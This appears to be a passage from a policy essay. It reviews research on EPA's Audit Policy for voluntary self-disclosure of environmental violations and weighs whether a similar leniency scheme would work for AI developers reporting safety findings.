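In 1995 EPA's Audit Policy made leniency permanent for many environmental violations. A company that promptly discloses a violation, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another can have its penalty reduced or waived. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) reports that nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003. It adds that EPA gave a loose assurance that it would not refer such cases for criminal prosecution.

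Many of the disclosed violations were minor. In one period that researchers examined, more than 90% were failures to file reports or keep records, although companies also disclosed illegal shipments of hazardous waste and missing pollution controls. Toffel and Short cite earlier work suggesting that companies did not report significant violations because the policy offered them unfavourable terms. A regulator that counted disclosures without examining their content could therefore overestimate how candid companies had become.

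Companies also seemed more willing to disclose when they expected to be caught. In research that Toffel and Short summarise, facilities were more likely to report themselves after an inspection, a prosecution or a warning that EPA was targeting their industry. EPA encouraged this by writing to small steel mills to offer them a chance to disclose violations before inspections increased. Other research has not found the link with inspections, so the effect is uncertain. But OpenAI's disclosure fits the pattern, since it came five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

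In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) asked whether companies that disclosed violations went on to behave better. They studied how often regulators inspected facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, how well the facilities complied, and whether they had abnormal events that released toxic pollution. They found that facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer such events on average, and that regulators reduced their scrutiny of those facilities.

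Both effects were strong among facilities that already had clean records, but the researchers found no evidence of either among facilities with worse histories. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), the final version of the research, concluded that companies that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing had improved both their compliance and environmental performance, and that the lighter enforcement they received was therefore warranted.

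Toffel and Short explain these results with signalling theory. A company can easily adopt a code of conduct without meaning to follow it, so a regulator learns little from the code. A company gives up more by admitting a violation, so the admission is more informative. This may be why the Audit Policy did better than many other voluntary programs. In most of the research they review, those programs had little connection with better performance.

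Because companies chose whether to disclose, it is hard to know what caused the improvement. A new manager who cared about pollution might have disclosed a facility's violations and reduced its emissions even without the Audit Policy. The results are better evidence that disclosure can identify well-run companies than that leniency improves how companies are run.

Regulators also have to check that companies deserve leniency, because a company might otherwise confess to something small to gain a reputation for honesty while hiding something worse. In 2022, EPA's inspector general found that the agency lacked adequate controls for screening electronic disclosures, according to Kirkland's *EPA to Increase Review of Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Violations*.

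EPA's Audit Policy would be difficult to copy for threshold findings. A finding breaks no law, so there is no penalty to waive, and a regulator could neither safely waive the safeguards nor stop private lawsuits. EPA also refuses leniency for repeated violations and for those that caused serious harm or may have created an imminent and substantial danger. Similar exclusions could deny leniency in the AI cases that governments most need to hear about.

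Leniency could still help with past failures to report, such as an internal-use summary that left out a finding. But rewarding developers who report their failures with fewer inspections would be dangerous. If EPA wrongly trusted one factory among thousands, the damage would usually be local, whereas a single developer might have a model that could attack computers around the world. Researchers would also struggle to learn whether the policy worked, because a dozen developers are far too few for a study like Toffel and Short's.
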